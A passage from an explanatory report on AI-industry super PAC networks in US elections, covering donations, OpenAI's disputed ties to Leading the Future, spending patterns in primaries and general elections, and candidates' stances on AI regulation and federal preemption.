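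OpenAI employees also objected over the Bores race, and Brockman then withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. OpenAI says his donations were personal, but Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes the head of Build American AI calling OpenAI one of his four funders. A spokesman for Leading the Future denied that the network had ever received money from the company.

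The two networks competed mostly in primaries. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited by HR NEWS. In one of those general elections, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost her Senate race in South Carolina, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

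The networks disagreed mainly about whether federal law should displace state AI laws, and their advertisements often didn't mention AI. Voters weren't choosing between positions on chip tracking or DNA screening, but the campaign made working together on those subjects more awkward because ARI's president was helping to run a campaign against candidates supported by FAI's corporate sponsors.

The candidates were harder to divide into camps. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that Leading the Future supported Jay Obernolte, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which includes yearly audits and emergency orders. Public First supported Celeste Maloy, a Republican who has proposed evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship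 but eventually supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.
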